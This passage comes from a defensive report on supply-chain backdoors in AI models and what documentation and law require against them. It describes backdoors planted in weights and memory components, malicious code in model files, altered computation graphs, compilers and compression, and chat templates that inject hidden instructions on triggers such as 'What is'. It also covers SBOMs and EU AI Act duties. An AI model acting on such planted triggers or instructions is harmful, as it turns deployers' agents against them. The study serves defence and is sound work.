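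The attacker must be able to change the weights before the deployer loads them. In the running example, the supplier can do this, as can anyone who republishes the supplier's model, or an intruder or dishonest employee at the laboratory, the supplier or the deployer. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft warns in its guidance that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker this access. The company has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

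### Edits to a memory component

An edit is easier to overlook in some new models because they have a large table of learned values alongside the main network, called the backbone. The model looks up entries that match the last few words of the text, and a learned control called a gate determines how strongly those entries influence the calculation. The table adds capacity without much extra computing, and developers can keep it in cheaper memory or distribute it separately.

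In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by changing only this component. Their main target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, released in August 2026. They retrained 0.019% of its weights, all in the part that processes the table's entries and passes them to the backbone. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refuses.

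On 115 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the modified model complied with 47.8% when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. The original model complied with 3.5% with the trigger and 1.7% without it. The team prepared a separate version of the modified model for a second benchmark. On 50 requests from that benchmark, it complied with 64.0% with the trigger and none without it. This version answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

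The backdoor is less reliable than Lazarus in the Nemotron model, but the payloads are hard to compare. A model that stops refusing also has to write a usable answer to each new request, while a Lazarus model only repeats one fixed command.

To test whether the backdoor worked through the memory component, the researchers built a very small model in which they could switch off each step separately. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time in this model, but the rate fell to 0.32% when they closed the gates, even though the trigger was still in the text and the backbone could still process it. They did not repeat this analysis on the large model.

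An auditor who checked only the backbone would miss this backdoor, and so would one who also checked the table, because the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next left every table entry unchanged. The altered weights are in the ordinary model files, so comparing all the files with the publisher's originals would expose the backdoor. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that does this using a signed list of the correct files, and it accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. As they point out, a signed list can't help if the publisher signed a model that already had a backdoor.

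### Code in model files

A model file should hold only data, but some formats can also hold instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. Kaspersky's *Trojans in AI models* gives the example of pickle, a standard Python format that the widely used PyTorch library relies on. Opening a pickle file can run any program its author put there. Some formats for TensorFlow, another library, have a similar weakness. Such code doesn't depend on the neural network and can take effect before the model produces any output.

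Criminals have used this method for years. Kaspersky reports that researchers found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in February 2024. A fifth of them opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face now warns users about models that can run code, and it mainly uses Safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code.

A safe format for the weights doesn't make the other files in the download safe. Model repositories usually include a configuration file, which can direct the loading software to Python programs in the same repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case the security company JFrog discovered on November 24, 2026. A new account had published what looked like a small fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model. Loading it with an option that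 permits code from the repository would have run a password-stealing program before the software read any weights.

An AI agent built the fake model and tested it on its own machine, and in doing so published its own access key and database password. A few hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

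A malicious download may not contain a model at all. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, says that fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 on Hugging Face mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, and that one of the most popular contained no neural network. Any functional test would expose such a fake, but only after its code had run. The deployer should therefore scan the files and first open them on an isolated machine that stores no passwords.

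### Changes to the architecture

Some file formats store the model's weights together with its architecture, which is represented as a computation graph that lists every operation and their order. An attacker can add a branch to the graph that checks for a trigger and changes the result when one is present. This requires no training and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Kaspersky describes a laboratory demonstration in which researchers added a branch to the graph of YOLO, a system that detects objects in video. YOLO then ignored people whenever a cup was also in the picture. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) reports another laboratory demonstration, in which an added branch bypassed a language model's safety restrictions.

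A backdoor of this kind can survive further training, the usual remedy, because training changes the weights but not the extra branch. Fogel and colleagues cite work in which architectural backdoors remained even after researchers replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the model again. However, an architecture is much easier to read than weights. A large model's graph may list thousands of operations, but most repeat from layer to layer, and an auditor can compare the graph with the one the developer published. If the format stores only weights, the auditor should check the code that defines the architecture, which may come from a well-known library or from the supplier's own repository.

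### Compilers

Before a model runs, a compiler often translates it into fast code for a particular type of chip. A compiler can add a backdoor during this translation, just as Thompson's compiler added one to the login command. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues built a compiler that does this to neural networks. The training data, weights and architecture were all clean, so examining only those would have revealed nothing. The researchers concluded that such a backdoor is hard to detect reliably anywhere except at the step where it enters.

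This method requires an attacker to tamper with the compiler or with the machine that runs it. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Simin Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works with unmodified compilers. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which slightly changes how the results round. The researchers exploited these changes to design models that behaved normally before compilation and had a working backdoor afterwards. The hardware-activated backdoor mentioned earlier exploits similar differences between chips.

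Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face with no known tampering. In 31 of them, they found inputs that produced a different result after compilation. These differences are accidental and most are probably harmless, but they mean that testing a model before compilation does not fully test the compiled version. No attack through a model compiler is known outside the laboratory. To investigate one, an auditor would need the compiled program and a record of the compiler version, options and machine used to produce it.

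### Chat templates and system prompts

A language model continues a single stretch of text. The software turns a conversation into that text using a chat template, a short program that marks where each message begins and ends. The template comes with the model and runs before every reply. It can also add sentences that the model reads but the chat window doesn't show to the user.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the BadEngram team, describes how someone can take a legitimate model, alter its template and republish it. When a trigger phrase appears, the altered template adds hidden instructions. The attacker needs no access to the training process or to the deployer's systems. The team tested eighteen models from seven families in four different programs (Pillar Security, *From discovery to large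 scale validation*). According to NHI Mgmt Group's *Chat template backdoors expose a new AI supply chain risk*, the templates could reduce the accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15%, and could make models include the attacker's web links more than 90% of the time. The weights were unchanged, and the models were following instructions, as their developers had trained them to do.

Attackers were using the method by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, which stores the weights and the template in one file. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. The number of victims is probably smaller than the title suggests, since one person can download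 a model repeatedly and not everyone who downloads a model runs it.

Three of the models closely resemble the running example. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that their trigger was the phrase "What is". When a user typed it, the template added a fake system instruction that told a coding agent with terminal access to download and run a script. The phrase is so common that almost any trial would have activated the backdoor early, so a deployer who tried the agent on an isolated machine and logged its commands would probably have caught it. A rarer trigger would have been much harder to find by testing, though no harder to find by reading the template.

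The other two models came from an account called Mir2k, which hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of each model file. Software that loads GGUF files ignores anything after the weights, so the models worked normally. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account uploaded them on November 22 and 24. On November 26 it replaced their templates with ones that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command, which unpacked the hidden program if the user copied and ran it. Someone who had read only the templates on November 25 would have approved them.

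Hugging Face disabled all five models, but a copy of one remained available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. Düzgün published a free tool that checks GGUF files for such templates and hidden programs. The count of five in more than three million is reassuring only about these methods, because this kind of scan can't find a backdoor in the weights.

Anyone who can edit the system prompt can use it in similar ways. The prompt usually belongs to the deployer or the maker of the agent software. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and afterwards published its prompts so that outsiders could follow changes. An auditor who examined only Grok's weights could not have found the cause. For both templates and prompts, the most useful evidence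 is a log of the complete text the model receives, including the parts users do not see.

### Compression

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. To run a large model on cheaper hardware, users often convert these to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. The conversion rounds each weight to one of a small set of values and normally makes the model only slightly worse.

Many different full-precision models round to the same compressed model, which an attacker can exploit. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues prepared models that behaved well at full precision and badly after rounding. The attacker only has to publish the full-precision file, and the victim triggers the bad behavior by compressing it with ordinary software.

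In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the team extended the attack to GGUF files. The compressed models produced insecure code, one of the payloads, up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision models. These were laboratory experiments, but the conditions for such an attack are common. Zeng and colleagues note that people often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of a model instead of the original release. Even thorough testing of the full-precision model would not reveal the problem, so the deployer has to test the compressed file and record who compressed it and with what software.

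### Examining the file that runs

| Entry point | What an attacker needs | What to examine | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including memory components | Write access before deployment, or a customer who downloads an altered copy | All weights files, compared with the original release | None known for Lazarus or BadEngram |
| Code in model files | An account on a model hub | Every file in the download, including configuration and Python files | Yes, since at least 2024 |
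| Architecture | The ability to alter and pass on the model's graph or code | The graph, or the code that defines the architecture | None known |
| Compiler | Control of the compiler, or a model designed to exploit a genuine one | The compiled program and the build record | None known |
| Chat template | An account on a model hub | The template, and a log of the full text the model receives | Yes, in November 2026 |
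| System prompt | Access to the deployed service or agent software | The prompt's change history and the same log | Yes, an unauthorised change at xAI in 2025 |
| Compression | The ability to publish a full-precision model | The compressed file, tested separately | None known |

The known attacks mostly used the easiest methods. An attacker who can get a victim to open a malicious file has little reason to edit a model's weights. The pattern also reflects what investigators can find, since scanners detect password-stealing programs and suspicious templates far more easily than a few altered weights.

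In the running example, an honest and careful company could easily examine the wrong model. Suppose its auditor tests the supplier's full-precision release and approves it. An engineer then finds the model doesn't fit on the company's hardware, downloads a compressed GGUF copy a stranger made, and runs it in agent software with a different system prompt. The weights, template and prompt now all differ from those the auditor tested, though the model still has the same name.

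The auditor should therefore start from the complete system as it will run, including the compressed weights, the template, the prompt, the compiled code and the type of chip. The company can record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does, and set the software not to start if a hash doesn't match. The company should also switch off automatic updates from the hub. If a file has to change, the auditor needs to examine the new version before the agent regains access to its terminal.

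## What the documentation must declare, and why it is proposed as a defence

A hash can confirm that a file has not changed since somebody examined it, but not what the file should do. The deployer therefore also needs a written declaration of the model's purpose, capabilities and origin, and of who is responsible for it. Security engineers have long used such declarations for conventional software, and proposals to require them for AI models now follow the same reasoning.

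### The argument for declaration

Suppose a supplier declares a complete list of what a model does. Any hidden functionality is then something the model does that isn't on the list. Anyone who sees such behaviour has found a breach, and doesn't have to prove that it is harmful or intended. Without a declaration, users can only argue about whether the behaviour is a fault or a feature. Users who noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions were in this position, because xAI had published no system card to compare the behaviour with.

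A declaration helps with only one part of catching a backdoor, however. The trigger has to appear, somebody has to see the payload, and that person has to recognise it as something the model should not do:

P(caught) = P(trigger appears) × P(someone sees the payload) × P(they recognise it)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. A good declaration raises only the probability of recognition. If the trigger is rare, a short trial will probably still miss the backdoor, however well the supplier has written the document.

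D can also be worded too broadly. If the supplier declares that its agent "can run any terminal command needed for its work", then downloading and running a stranger's script arguably falls inside D, and the payload of the Lazarus attack does not breach it. Nobody can list every output of a coding agent in advance, so a useful declaration limits the agent's actions. For example, it may state that the agent connects only to the company's code repository and two named package registries, and never reads files that hold access keys. Ordinary software outside the model can check limits like these. If they are too tight, the agent will break them during legitimate work, and the staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

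A record of origin (provenance) narrows down where tampering could have happened. If the file on the deployer's machine matches the one the supplier released, nobody altered it in between. The remaining possible sources are the supplier, the laboratory that made the base model, and the people who could write to their data. The record also helps after an incident. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains poisoned data, a company with a list of its models' datasets can find out the same day whether it is affected. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives faster response as a benefit of such lists.

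The defence also relies on liability, because a named supplier that guarantees the absence of undeclared functions has something to lose if the guarantee is false. In the simplest model, this deters an attacker whose gain G is smaller than p × L, where p is the chance that a victim can hold the attacker responsible and L is the resulting loss. The anonymous operator of the Mir2k account, who hid a remote-control program in the account's models on Hugging Face, risked little more than losing the account. Liability also gives an honest supplier a reason to check its contractors and datasets. However, it works only against someone a court can reach, and how much the law adds to a contract depends on the jurisdiction.

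### Certification against undeclared capabilities

The State Technical Commission of Russia turned this reasoning into a formal test in *Защита от несанкционированного доступа к информации* ("Protection against unauthorised access to information", 1999). It classifies the software in security products by how strictly evaluators check that it has no undeclared capabilities. The classification covers Russian and imported products, including security functions built into operating systems and applications, but not cryptographic software. In Russian practice, an undeclared capability is a function that the documentation omits or misdescribes and that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Like hidden functionality, it need not be deliberate.

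*Russian IT Security Certification Scheme* (Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov, 2014) describes how certification works. A developer or vendor requests and pays for an evaluation. An accredited laboratory analyses the source code, by reading and running it, to find errors and undeclared functions. It also tests whether the product meets its specification, and a certification body then certifies the results. The scheme had 40 laboratories and nine certification bodies by 2014. Companies still sell help with the process. For example, *FSTEK Certification* on ibtrans.ru explains how to apply to FSTEC, the federal agency in charge, for certification of the "Absence of Undeclared Capabilities".

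The older Russian rules did not require laboratories to look for ordinary vulnerabilities, and few did. Barabanov and colleagues report that after newer rules required this search, their own laboratory found vulnerabilities in half of the products submitted under those rules. They do not give the number of products, and a laboratory that sells evaluations has an interest in showing that they are needed. A vulnerability is also not the same as an undeclared function. Still, the result is a good reason to ask what evaluators had to look for before a product was certified.

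The larger difficulty is applying the method to a trained model. A Russian evaluator can compare the documentation with the source code, and by 2014 more of the leading foreign developers were giving laboratories access to their source code. The supplier of an open-weight model gives even more complete access, but no evaluator can read the weights as a list of functions. If a regulator applied the Russian documentation requirements to AI, evaluators could not check the documents against the model in the same way, and that check is what made the documents valuable.

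### Early AI ethics guidance

The engineering association IEEE brought several of these ideas into AI ethics with *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft for public discussion. The draft called for engineers to document their systems' data flows, performance, limitations and risks. Its law committee suggested that nobody should release an AI agent without an identity tag, so that someone is always legally accountable for it. The draft also advised engineers to use black-box components "only with extraordinary caution", because nobody can fully inspect or validate their results by ordinary means.

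By the First Edition of 2019, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* had turned this into general principles. It should always be possible to discover the basis of any decision and who is legally responsible for a system. Makers and operators should register the system's main parameters, including its intended use, training data, algorithms and optimisation goals. In the recommendations on black-box components, the warning about extraordinary caution has given way to advice that engineers assess and reduce the risks.

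Neither the transparency principle nor the accountability principle mentions hidden functions. IEEE was mainly concerned with systems too complicated for their users to understand, whereas a backdoor is a function that somebody understands very well and conceals. Some of the proposed measures suit both problems. A register of training data and optimisation goals would help anyone investigating a backdoor, and so would a secure log like an aircraft's flight recorder. Another proposal, a button that makes a household robot explain what it has just done, would be less helpful, since an attacker can train a model to give an innocent explanation for a payload.

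International policy has since adopted the same general aim. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls on those who develop and operate AI to provide "meaningful information" about systems, including their capabilities and limitations. A supplier could satisfy this wording with a page of generalities, so a deployer needs something more specific.

### What functional visibility requires

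Functional visibility means that the people who rely on a system can learn what it can do, both by reading its documentation and by observing it. It has four parts.

The declared purpose is the job the supplier offers the model for, such as fixing bugs in Python projects. The documentation should also declare capabilities and limits, because a model can do much that is unrelated to its purpose. A coding model can usually also write a persuasive email or search a disk for passwords, and the deployer needs to know this before giving it a terminal. The limits should include subjects the model refuses to work on or handles badly. A supplier that had tested DeepSeek-R1 as CrowdStrike did could have declared that it often refuses coding requests for Falun Gong and writes weaker code for some other groups, and customers could then have planned around these defects.

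Observable operation means the deployer can see what the system does while it works. For an agent, this requires a log of the full text the model receives, every command it issues and every network connection it opens. Software outside the model should keep the log so the agent cannot edit it.

The deployer also needs notice of changes, because a declaration describes only one version. IEEE gives the example of cars that download a self-parking function no independent reviewer has assessed. The owner's manual then describes the car as it was before the download. Mir2k deliberately did something similar when it replaced the templates of models that people could already download. Useful notice comes before the change, lists the affected files and leaves time to examine them.

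### Model cards and datasheets

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document in a standard format that accompanies a trained model. It covers the model's details, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the factors that affect its performance, the measures and data used to evaluate it, its training data, its results, and ethical considerations and caveats. They mainly wanted to reveal unfairness, so they asked for separate results for different groups of people and for combinations of those groups. An average can conceal, for example, a face-analysis system's poor performance on older women.

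This way of reporting can also reveal some accidental hidden functionality. If DeepSeek-R1's card had included the security of the code the model wrote for different kinds of customer, the weaker results might have shown up. But somebody has to choose the groups, and a backdoor's trigger defines a group that only the attacker knows about. A model card can therefore be complete, honest and based on careful tests, and still contain no sign of a backdoor.

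Timnit Gebru and colleagues did the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. They took the name from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics. Their questions cover why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. One question particularly relevant to poisoning is whether outsiders can contribute to the dataset and, if so, whether anyone checks their contributions. A deployer can learn from the answer whether strangers could have added to the data, but not whether any of them poisoned it.

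Model cards and datasheets are mostly prose for people to read. A company that runs hundreds of models also needs records that software can search, which an AI bill of materials is meant to provide.

### The G7 minimum elements

Software companies already use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of what an SBOM for AI should contain at minimum. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven G7 countries and the European Commission took part. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters, and the table shows what each cluster could help a deployer discover.

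| Cluster | Main contents | What it could help expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the record, when and with what tool; the author's signature | An altered or outdated record | False statements by the author |
| System-level properties | Components, data flows, outside services, intended application | An undeclared component or network connection | A payload that uses a declared connection |
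| Models | Producer, version, lineage, training methods, hash of the model file | An unexpected base model; a file that someone changed later | A backdoor already in the file when the producer computed the hash |
| Dataset properties | Sources, collection, processing, labelling, hashes | Data that outsiders could write to; a dataset with known poison | Unknown poison in a reputable source; traits passed on through another model's output |
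| Infrastructure | Libraries, runtime software, firmware, link to a hardware list | A compromised version of a library or compiler | A model designed to exploit a genuine compiler |
| Security properties | Protective measures, certificates, links to known vulnerabilities | A flaw that someone has already reported | A new backdoor |
| Key performance indicators | Security measurements, uptime, response times | Sabotage that makes the system worse | A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact |

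Some details are more useful against tampering than they look. The metadata cluster includes the stage at which the author generated the record, such as before or after the build, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. This matters because a list made from the source code of Thompson's compiler would have been correct but left out the backdoor in the binary. The working group also separates the record's author from the model's producer, so an independent auditor can write a record for a supplier's model.

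The elements cover some entry points poorly. None is specifically for the chat template or the system prompt. The hash of a GGUF file covers its template as well as its weights, but a template in a separate file needs its own hash. No element specifically covers who compressed the weights or what software they used, although an author could add this to the model's lineage.

The working group considered including an element for a system's autonomy, which would help users judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It left this element out because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules. This is a serious omission for an agent with terminal access, and the deployer should add the element.

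The elements are voluntary, and the author may enter "unknown" for several of them, including the model's version and hash. ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops. The AI elements supplement those for ordinary software, which American and allied agencies updated in July 2026 in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The agent in the running example needs both sets, since an attacker could enter through an ordinary library as easily as through the model.

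The working group itself says that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This works well for known problems, because a scanner can match a library's version number with a published flaw. However, a newly planted backdoor is not in any database.

### How complete published documentation is

Most published documentation falls well short of these formats. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most described the model's training, but fewer than a fifth had a completed section on limitations, and about as few had one on evaluation. A deployer would compare the model's behaviour with these two sections. Many other models on the site had no card.

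Large developers also leave a lot out of their documentation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the index added new questions and covered some companies for the first time. Scores in 2025 ranged widely, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney at 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, so deployers can seldom learn much about it, and it is the easiest place for an outsider to insert malicious material.

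Both studies measured whether developers had published information and could not establish whether it was true, so a supplier could score well with a detailed but false document. Their figures also date from 2025 or earlier, before the G7 list appeared.

Incomplete documentation weakens the argument for declaration in practice. If most honest suppliers leave the limitations blank, a deployer cannot use a blank to judge whether a supplier is dishonest. Gaps would become informative only if buyers routinely refused models that have them.

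### The record for the coding model

The company in the running example can ask for more than the public model card, because it is a customer. The record below combines the G7 elements with fields for the template, the compression and the agent's permissions.

| Field | What the supplier should state | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Legal name, country, security contact and the person who signs the record | Only an account name on a model hub |
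| Base model | Exact name, version and hash, and where the supplier obtained it | "Unknown", or a version that the laboratory never released |
| Later changes | Every fine-tune, merge, adapter and direct edit, with dates and the people responsible | Changes that the supplier cannot attribute to anyone |
| Fine-tuning data | Sources, number of examples, who could add to them, and any model that generated them | No account of where the recorded agent sessions came from, or refusal to let an auditor see the data in confidence |
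| Files | A complete list with a hash for each, including configuration files and programs | A file that must run code on loading and that the supplier will not explain |
| Compression | Who compressed the weights, with what software and settings, and which version the supplier tested | A compressed file of unknown origin |
| Template and prompt | The full text of both | Refusal to show them, or an instruction for certain inputs that the supplier cannot justify |
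| Purpose and permissions | The tasks, commands, folders and network addresses that the agent needs | "Any action necessary", with no limits |
| Limits | Known failures, and subjects on which the model refuses or performs worse | Concealment of a failure that the supplier knew about |
| Data leaving the machine | What the system sends, to whom and for what purpose | A connection that the customer cannot switch off and the supplier cannot explain |
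| Tests | What the supplier tested, on which files and with what results, including failures | Results for a different model under the same name |
| Changes | Advance notice, with new hashes and a list of differences | A right to replace files without notice |
| Guarantee | A signed statement that the supplier knows of no other functions and accepts liability for false entries | Refusal to sign |

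Some unknowns are acceptable. The supplier probably can't list the web pages in the base model's pretraining data, because the laboratory never published them. It should write "unknown", and the deployer should treat that as a remaining risk. But a supplier that does not know what is in its own fine-tuning data, or who compressed its own files, either has poor control of its work or is hiding something, and the deployer should reject the model in either case.

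The guarantee will probably be the hardest entry to get. Open licences such as Apache 2.0 provide the software "as is" and disclaim any warranty, so a company that downloads the model for free gets no guarantee. It may have to pay the supplier for a contract that includes one, or choose a model from a firm that offers such a contract. If it uses the free download anyway, it should fill in as much of the record as it can itself and assume that it will bear any loss.

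### Objections to relying on documents

A malicious supplier writes its own documentation and is unlikely to declare a backdoor in it. In the experiment by Syros and colleagues, an attacker could have answered nearly every question in the record truthfully, including those about the base model, the training method, the hashes and the improved benchmark result. The attacker would have had to lie only about the training data, by omitting the poisoned examples. To expose the omission, an auditor might have to repeat the training with the declared data and compare the result with the supplied model.

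Defenders of documentation reply that specific lies are risky for the supplier. A supplier that made only vague statements can claim a misunderstanding, but one that signed a false list of training files has given its victim evidence of fraud. A more specific record also has more entries that somebody can check against independent evidence. This is a good argument when the supplier is an established company with assets and a reputation, but a weak one when the supplier is a criminal using a stolen identity or a state that can protect its agents from foreign courts. It also fails if an employee or intruder planted the backdoor without the supplier's knowledge, because the person who signed the record believed it was true.

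Even an honest supplier does not know everything its model has learned. DeepSeek-R1's weaker code and Grok's searches may be examples of this. IEEE acknowledged in 2016 that developers would probably be unable to guarantee that AI systems behave as intended in every circumstance. It added that descriptions of such systems might have to be partly retrospective, and that responsibility for the resulting harm stays with the people who build, test and use them.

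Nobody can honestly sign a declaration that a large model has no functions beyond those listed. The supplier can sign a narrower one about what it did, what it tested and what it found, which is why the guarantee in the record covers only functions that the supplier knows of. The contract can also make the supplier pay for undeclared behaviour even if the supplier did not know about it, much as a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it could not see. This compensates the deployer and encourages better testing, but it also raises the price, and a small supplier may go bankrupt before it pays.

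Detailed documents can also help attackers. A list of the websites in a training set shows where to plant poisoned data, and a list of library versions shows which published flaws to try. A public record that names the deployer's agent software would reveal which command format to prepare for.

The usual answer is to give different readers different amounts of detail. IEEE expected the necessary level of transparency to vary between users, certifiers, accident investigators and the public, and pointed to aerospace and medicine as fields that combine trade secrets with outside oversight. The supplier in the running example could publish a summary and give the full record to the company's auditor in confidence. The company should keep its own system prompt, permissions and alarm settings private, because they would help an attacker a lot and other customers very little. Secrecy about the model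 itself offers less protection, because anyone can download and study an open-weight model, and the attacker may have made it.

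## What laws and official standards require

The company in the running example would have a legal right to very little of that record. Governments and standards bodies have published several texts on documenting and securing AI, some of which mention data poisoning or backdoors. But most of the texts are voluntary, and the binding ones leave out many open-weight models and most ordinary coding tools.

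### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest documentation duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An agent that fixes bugs for a software company would normally not be high-risk, but if the company built the same model into a product for screening job applicants, that product would be. The company would then be the product's "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name.

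Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the system's purpose and architecture, the origin of the training data, any pre-trained components from other firms, the cybersecurity measures, and signed and dated test reports. The requirement closest to hidden functionality is that the provider describe foreseeable unintended outcomes. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but customers have no right to it.

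Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give customers instructions for use. These must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, and any known circumstances that could affect its accuracy or security. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically but leaves the provider some choice about which events, so a log could meet the requirement without containing the full text a model received.

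Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which means tampering with pre-trained components. The article doesn't mention backdoors by name, but data and model poisoning are two of the main ways to plant one. A provider that built its product on a model fine-tuned by a stranger would have to be able to explain how it dealt with that risk. The article is less useful against a provider that plants a backdoor in its own system, since that provider is not an unauthorised outsider.

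Providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. Independent assessors assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. An assessor who can't determine in other ways whether a biometric system complies may ask for access to the trained model, including its weights.

The Act leaves the details of what counts as an adequate measure to harmonised standards, and authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the law. The European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

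This delay was one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also simplifies the documentation that small and medium-sized companies have to write. This will save small suppliers money, but deployers usually know least about these suppliers.

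### General-purpose models and the open-source exemption

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

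Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep two sets of documents. The first, set out in Annex XI, is for the AI Office and national authorities on request. It covers the model's design, training and test results, and the type, origin and selection of its data. The second, set out in Annex XII, is shorter and is for companies that build the model into their own systems. Neither annex mentions backdoors or poisoning, but Annex XI requires the developer to describe how it detects unsuitable data sources, and a careful developer might include its checks for poisoned data there.

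A company that builds a coding agent around another developer's model is normally entitled to the second set. However, Article 53 exempts developers from both sets if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and the Act's recitals exclude models that the developer charges for.

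An exempt developer must still publish a summary of its training content. Under the Commission's template for this summary, large developers list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected. A deployer can use the list to find out whether the model was trained on sites that anyone can edit, but the list doesn't identify individual documents, and an attacker could put 250 poisoned ones on a single site.

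The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act as adopted presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against cyberattack. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer, but it does not approve models before release.

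The small firm that fine-tuned the model in the running example probably has no duties under these rules. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Few fine-tunes use nearly that much. Even if the firm exceeded that threshold, it would only have to document its own changes. The Act therefore requires no record of most fine-tuning data, where Syros and colleagues put the poison in their experiment.

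### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts wrote it, and Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the work on transparency. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Researchers used Alibaba's Qwen models in several of the attacks described above.

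The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's identity, licence, architecture, intended uses, training method, data, and energy and computing use. The form has a field for evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash, and marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and protect them from unintended changes. The form has no field for known hidden behaviour or the results of a search for backdoors.

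The chapter does let a company building on the model ask for any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the signatory normally has 14 days to provide it. The company could use this right to ask whether and how the developer had looked for backdoors. The signatory may withhold trade secrets, and the whole chapter has the same open-source exemption as the Act.

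The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and most of it is about assessing and reducing those risks in general. In one of its ten commitments, signatories promise to protect their models against unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. This duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it never applies to a model that is less capable than one people can already download. These exemptions make sense for theft, because anyone can already download the model or a more capable one, but much less sense for tampering. An insider can plant a backdoor in a less capable model as easily as in the best one, and other companies may still build on it. Banerjee and Aarne's criticism that AI security neglects integrity applies well to this part of the Code.

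An appendix on insiders recommends background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, and checks of the training data for signs of tampering.

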